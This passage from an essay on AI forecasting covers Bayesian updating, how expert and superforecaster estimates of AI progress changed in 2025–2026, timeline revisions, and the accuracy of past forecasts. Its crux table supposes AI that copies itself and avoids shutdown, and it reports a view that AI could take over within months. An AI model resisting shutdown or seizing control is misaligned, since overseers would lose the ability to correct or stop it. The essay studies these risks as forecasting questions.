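| Total | 100% | | 14.66% | 100% | 100% |

The products add up to 14.66%, which is the overall chance of a breakthrough. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

The update depends only on the ratios between the three chances. If they had been 0.2%, 1% and 4%, the breakthrough would have been a tenth as likely, but the forecaster should still have arrived at 4%, 33% and 63%. A surprising event is evidence of rapid progress only if it is more likely when progress is rapid than when it is not.

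Estimates of danger change less than estimates of progress. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we guess 5% for moderate progress, the breakthrough would raise the overall risk from 5.3% to 8.0%. The chance of rapid progress almost triples, but the risk rises by only about half, because the experts don't think even rapid progress makes a catastrophe likely.

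A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A second, independent breakthrough with the same odds would raise the chance of rapid progress from 63% to 88%, but another newspaper article about the first breakthrough should leave it at 63%.

### Too much movement and too little

Before the news arrives, the forecaster in the example sees a 14.66% chance that their estimate will rise to 63% and an 85.34% chance that it will fall to 16%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 23%, which is where the forecaster started. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, this average always equals the current estimate. A person who says 23% today but expects to say 40% next year already has a reason to say 40%. Forecasters can expect to change their minds, and may know that a small fall is more likely than a large rise, but they can't expect their estimates to move up or down on average.

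The same logic limits how much they should move in total. The uncertainty in a probability *p* can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. On average, the squared changes in a forecast should add up to the uncertainty they remove:

E[Σ(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁)²] = E[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)]

Here *p*₀ is the first forecast and *p*ₙ the last. For the chance of rapid progress in the example, both sides come to 0.027.

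Suppose someone's forecast goes from 20% to 60% and back, twice. The squared changes add up to 0.64, but the person ends up as uncertain as they started, which suggests they overreacted to each piece of news. Suppose someone else goes from 50% to 5% in 45 steps of one percentage point. Their uncertainty falls by about 0.2, but the squared changes add up to only 0.0045. This person reacted too little each time, and anyone watching could have guessed the next step. Either pattern could be luck on a single question, so the test is convincing only over many questions.

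### How far LEAP's panel moved

Answers to LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 are unusually good evidence of changing opinion, because the same people answered it twice, nine months apart, and the deadline stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters, and separately compared those of the public.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
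|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. Among experts, the share favouring level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

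Of the 264, 74% ended up within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. That is a lot of movement for nine months. For a forecast of a quantity, the squared changes in the mean should match the fall in the variance. The experts' combined distribution in 2026 had a variance of about 1.3. If half of that was individual uncertainty, as on LEAP's other questions, a typical panelist's forecast had a variance of about 0.65, which would fall to zero by the time AI's impact in 2040 was known. The changes of more than a level, when squared and averaged over all panelists, come to at least 0.26, or 40% of that variance. If evidence had arrived at a steady rate, the figure for nine months would have been about 5%.

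This calculation is rough, and the nine months were eventful. But panelists who had seen much the same news moved in opposite directions in fairly similar numbers, so much of the movement was probably noise. For example, a panelist might have read "technology of the century" differently the second time.

Shifts in the average are more trustworthy, because noise mostly cancels out. The panel has about 60 superforecasters. If each had moved up or down one level at random, their average would typically have changed by about 0.13 levels, a third of the actual rise.

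A yearly survey can also go out of date almost immediately. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could do with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that most forecasters have been too slow to expect progress. If so, the panel's upward revisions were late rather than excessive.

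The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's tenth wave shifted its focus to AI's possible benefits. If the institute repeats the impact question yearly, the next answers will come in 2027. In September 2026 the institute launched a faster alternative, a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. AI models don't drop out of a panel, but whenever a newer model replaces an old one, a change in the forecast could be due to the new model rather than to events in the world.

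### Dates that move without new evidence

Most published forecasts lack LEAP's matched comparison, so a change in the headline figure can have several causes.

Survey estimates can also change because the sample is different. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. New evidence is a plausible explanation, since ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, but the 2023 survey also had nearly four times as many respondents and drew them from more conferences and journals. The surveys can't show how much of the shift came from people changing their minds. Nor can they show this for the fall in the share of respondents who saw a serious chance of an extremely bad outcome.

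The group of forecasters on Metaculus also changes, because anyone can join. In 2020 the median date on its main AGI question was around 2070, and by the end of 2024 it was 2031. New members alone could hardly explain a shift that large, but they could explain a shift of a year or two.

Estimates can also appear to change because they are summarised differently. For rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a mean answer of 23% in 2025 and a median answer of 20% in February 2026. Switching from means to medians could produce that difference by itself, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that experts had become more sceptical of rapid progress.

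Forecast dates also move as time passes. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and nothing that people learn changes this. The median arrival date is then always between six and seven years away, so it moves a year later after each year without AGI, even without surprising news. The chance of AGI within the original ten years starts at 65% and falls to 61% after one year without it. This fall is consistent with the rule against predictable movement, because it is balanced by the 10% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%.

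News reports sometimes confuse a forecast's *mode*, the single most likely year, with its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old mode with its new median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. A newspaper that printed the mode in April and the median in December would report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

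### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The same article gives an unusually full history of two people's forecasts. These are Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, with the reasons Lifland gave:

| Date of forecast | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | (Starting point) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
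| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's own model, and higher scores on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The model's final results |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
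| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

The first five changes all went in the same direction, which is the pattern underreaction would produce. In 2021 Lifland was discounting the views of people who worked on AI, on the grounds that the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. That suspicion was reasonable, but it may have slowed the response to real evidence. Five changes by one person can't establish underreaction, especially since the rule that estimates shouldn't move predictably applies to probabilities and averages rather than medians.

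Daniel Kokotajlo's largest jump, from a median of about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by November, is between forecasts of different events. The first date is for human-level machine intelligence, and the second is for a "point of no return". The later changes are easier to interpret. The median was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, then moved later in steps, reaching December 2030 by January 2026, partly because events were unfolding more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario.

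In 2026 both forecasters moved their estimates the other way. The next table gives their median dates for an automated coder, the first of the group's milestones.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its test, and recent models had done well on it. The length of software task that AI could handle seemed to be doubling every four months or so, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of task an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace.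 So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift came from lowering the requirement rather than from faster progress.

By August the group had two more ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simple version of the second. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The *extra* speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, this happens in May 2028.

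Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would give a date of November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Two people with the same data could therefore reach dates six months apart, depending on how much they trusted others' intuitions. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the settings for all three.

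The August forecasts were also explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. Until then the authors had not decided whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so anyone who had been allowing for them would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

### The November report

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August the estimate was 70–90%. In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. These measures cover different things, but the change was still startling. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later,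 the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues used Bayesian updating by simulation as one of their methods. Their model produces many possible histories of AI. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and in those the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only about 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical of the histories kept in the first step.

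The method is sound if the model is roughly right, but even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of such a speed-up was less than 4%. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulated histories would pass the filter, and those would be extreme cases that nobody had checked closely. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors that might explain the surprise but reached no firm conclusion.

METR's estimate could also be wrong. Suppose the chance of such a speed-up was 4% beforehand, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that it is real is only 25%. Someone who thinks METR would report a speed-up that isn't real only 1% of the time would put the chance at 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two careful people could read the same report and disagree about whether to change their plans. The group also had other evidence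 of fast progress, which supports a larger update than the report alone.

Many others also revised their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also covers many people who remain sceptical. The agreement among those who revised their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were largely responding to the same report. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, many of these forecasts are too early.

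### Sceptics and worried experts look for a crux

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they tried, in April and May 2023, to identify in advance which news would bring two opposing camps together. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others recommended by the study's funder or its contacts. Lohn used these two groups' estimates to illustrate Belief and Plausibility.

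The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with a worried participant, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux was a question, usually one that would be resolved by 2030, whose answer would change their estimates as much as possible on average. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

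| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4.

The search produced about 250 ideas, of which the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how dangerous AI would be if it happened, and the organisers calculated the danger if it did not. These are the medians for four of the events:

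| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | Worried | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
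| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

The first crux was the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The table shows that each side expects its own estimate to stay the same on average, but can expect the other side's to change. A worried participant who sees a 25% chance that evaluators will find such an AI should expect the median sceptic's estimate to rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance should expect the median worried estimate to end up near 22.8%. Both changes would narrow the gap only slightly.

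Some popular topics were even less useful. The median participant in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk on learning whether US economic growth averages more than 4% a year, or whether AI writes published review articles and best-selling apps by itself. AI solving new mathematics problems would raise the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Sceptics wanted evidence of AI actually seeking power or contributing to lethal technologies, while the worried group cared more about whether alignment research was working, so an answer that reassured one group would often mean little to the other.

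Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Sceptics therefore can't expect to raise their estimates much, however open-minded they are. But this doesn't explain why the worried group expected to move so little on most questions. Their estimate of 25% could have risen or fallen a lot, and the question about alignment researchers shows that some news would change it substantially.

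The 2030 deadline may have mattered more. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics are right, little that happens by 2030 could reveal much about that event. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

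The participants may also have missed better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how estimates would change if several surprising events occurred together, and sceptics who would treat one alarming test result as a fluke might react very differently to five. The two groups could also have imagined different events from the same words. A worried person who reads that an AI "resisted shutdown" might picture it fighting off a government, while a sceptic might picture a program that met the definition on a technicality.

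Misunderstanding seems a less likely cause, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments. The choice of participants probably contributed. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and people who have held a view through years of argument are unlikely to drop it in eight weeks. A random group of 22 experts might have converged more.

Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the dispute to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many species that died out after humans arrived. No test result by 2030 could easily refute either view, because neither is a forecast about AI.

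For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to important new information, though conformity could also explain it. A sceptic may be unable to say what evidence would be convincing, yet still trust other superforecasters to recognise it when it comes.

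## How accurate the forecasts have been

The outcomes of past forecasts are a partial test of whether superforecasters deserve that trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the participants' forecasts.

### The tournament's short-range questions

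Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

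On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
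| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

By Bayes' theorem, the Olympiad result alone should multiply an observer's odds that the experts' view of AI progress is right by nearly four, the ratio of 8.6% to 2.3%. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which is far too large because the same general improvement in language models led to all four.

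On the climate questions, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

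The institute found no support for trusting the experts' estimate of extinction from AI over the superforecasters', which was one-eighth as high. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores also cover questions about climate and weapons, so they only roughly measure how well someone understands AI.

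More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP's panelists began forecasting three years after the tournament, when ChatGPT and its successors were already out, but they still underestimated AI progress. Todd, a panelist, has compared several of the panel's forecasts with what happened.

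| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI does with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
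| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | Proof in September 2026, but the question is still open |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and more than doubled in the next nine months. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, a score that AI reached about four years early. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of the test's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test can hardly measure any further progress.

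Todd, whose own forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most, blames two mistakes. The first was often picking a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. The second was expecting scores to rise by a fixed number of points each year, when at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives a forecast of 20% two years later, while doubling each year gives 40%.

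Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and so has some stake in the claim that sceptics underestimated AI. Todd also chose the questions, but that choice could not explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

Company leaders, whom many people accuse of hype, were fairly accurate. Todd found that what they predicted would happen within six months generally took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, an especially aggressive scenario, underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

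Some of the misses are less serious than they look. The starting figure that LEAP gave panelists for AI's share of work was only about half the later estimate. A panelist who expected the share to double within months would have answered 4% and seemed too cautious only because the starting figure was too low.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now, though they underestimated what it could do. This matters for the impact scale because reaching Level 8 by 2040 would require AI to change society, and nothing in the short record so far suggests that panelists are too cautious about predicting such change.

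### How long a task AI can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with 80% success. The 50% horizon is defined the same way for 50% success, and is longer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. Experts expected almost the same, and the public expected 3 hours. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon was already in that range in May.

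*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's update of November 20, in which the best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is probably a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are. If the 80% horizon has doubled at the same rate since May, extrapolation puts it at about 12 hours now and means it passed eight hours in early October. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. In October, Todd took a more modest view, that a forecast of 6 hours for the end of the year seemed on track. On either figure, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was much too low.

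People who work on these measurements have made the same mistake. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By early March the best horizon had risen from five hours to around 12, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November AI was already near the top of Cotra's range, which is about one working week.

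Measurements are uncertain for tasks this long. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

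Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth did not slow once the best models passed 30 minutes, though a forecaster who knew this in 2025 might reasonably have expected it to. This makes the recent doublings more significant than some of the earlier ones.

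### A Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settles one of them by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

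But LEAP's question is still open, because it counts a solution only when the Clay institute reports one. Clay's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If Clay follows that timetable, LEAP probably can't resolve the question as "yes" before late 2028. This rule means LEAP doesn't have to judge the mathematics itself, but anyone who looks only at resolved questions will miss the most striking result on the list.

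The 60% was not a bad forecast in the narrow sense that the experts thought success more likely than not, but success came surprisingly early. A 60% chance spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040 is about 6% a year, and most panelists presumably thought success less likely in the first year than in later ones. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind.

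### What forecasts over 25 years have shown

These questions either covered a few years or asked about events that happened early. The evidence for longer periods comes from geopolitics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change.

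| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast clearly more accurately than generalists. When they gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting proliferation more often. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation.

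Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the underlying science may explain the difference. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has a comparable theory of why states break up. Forecasts of AI capabilities can draw on something like that engineering, namely trends in computing power and test scores. Forecasts of whether people will lose control of AI, or use it to kill on a large scale, are probably more like forecasts of border changes.

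The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. It was also deliberately easy, because it used only variables that rarely change. AI changes quickly, so even the proliferation specialists' success is an optimistic guide to how well AI experts can forecast as far as 2050.

Many forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates over time. A 10% risk in each five-year period comes to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years, but most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower totals than this formula implies. The same error could explain part of the fall in yearly risk after 2050 in LEAP's estimates of catastrophe.

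In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation specialists said 11% and generalists 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they may have been lucky. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2022, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better score did not help anyone choose between those two forecasts.

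Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it severely penalizes forecasters for dismissing a disaster that then happens. If one forecaster had given that disaster a 1% chance and another 0.1%, their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9.

### Errors about capability and errors about harm

Since 2022, forecasts of what AI can do have mostly predicted progress too late, so capabilities will probably arrive earlier than the median dates in LEAP's forecasts. Forecasts of harm can't be corrected in the same way, because there has been no AI catastrophe to check them against and the closest evidence is mixed. AI matched expert virologists on a test years before most biosecurity forecasters expected, but novices with AI then did far worse in a real laboratory than forecasters had predicted.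 Developers have sometimes predicted their own models' danger levels a few weeks ahead, but those levels also measure capability rather than harm.

Waiting to see what happens will do little to show whose forecasts were better. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% and another at 20%. If none happens, the first had given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 80%, so the result favours the first forecast by only about 1.2 to 1. LEAP's smaller harm event will provide evidence sooner, since the experts' answers imply about a 15.5% chance that it happens by 2031, but that evidence will be a single yes-or-no result.

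The errors about speed have some bearing on danger because the experts' estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses. For 2050, the median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe overall and 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid. Someone who accepted those figures and became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their estimate from 2% to 5%. That is a substantial increase, but the new estimate would still be far below those of people who expect doom, and it assumes the 5% is right. The tournament gives no reason to think that people who forecast benchmarks well are better at judging what happens after AI passes them.

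### AI systems as forecasters

AI has improved at forecasting faster than expected. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled humans. The LEAP forecasts were about AI beating the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them.

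Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a reply to the February results, explains why a win there might mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections come from LEAP's panelists and are reasonable:

- AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for difficulty adds uncertainty.
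- Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data counts for more than judgement.
- The institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one may pass the mark by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 64%.
- Longer-range questions, which need more judgement, are still waiting for answers.

At the time, superforecasters also did clearly better than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 (lower is better). The July announcement has since made the overall ranking out of date, but the objections to the design still apply.

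Metaculus avoids the first of these problems by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of a team of the best AI forecasters against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
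| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals are better, but four of the ten individually beat every AI system. The choice of systems also matters, since a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the best ten.

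In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. A year earlier, De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By November, Alexander was writing that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

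Alexander next asks how much this skill declines on less traditional questions, beginning with conditional ones. Estimates of AI danger depend most on these, such as how much rapid progress would raise the chance of catastrophe. AI can easily answer thousands of them, but researchers can score only the ones whose conditions come true.
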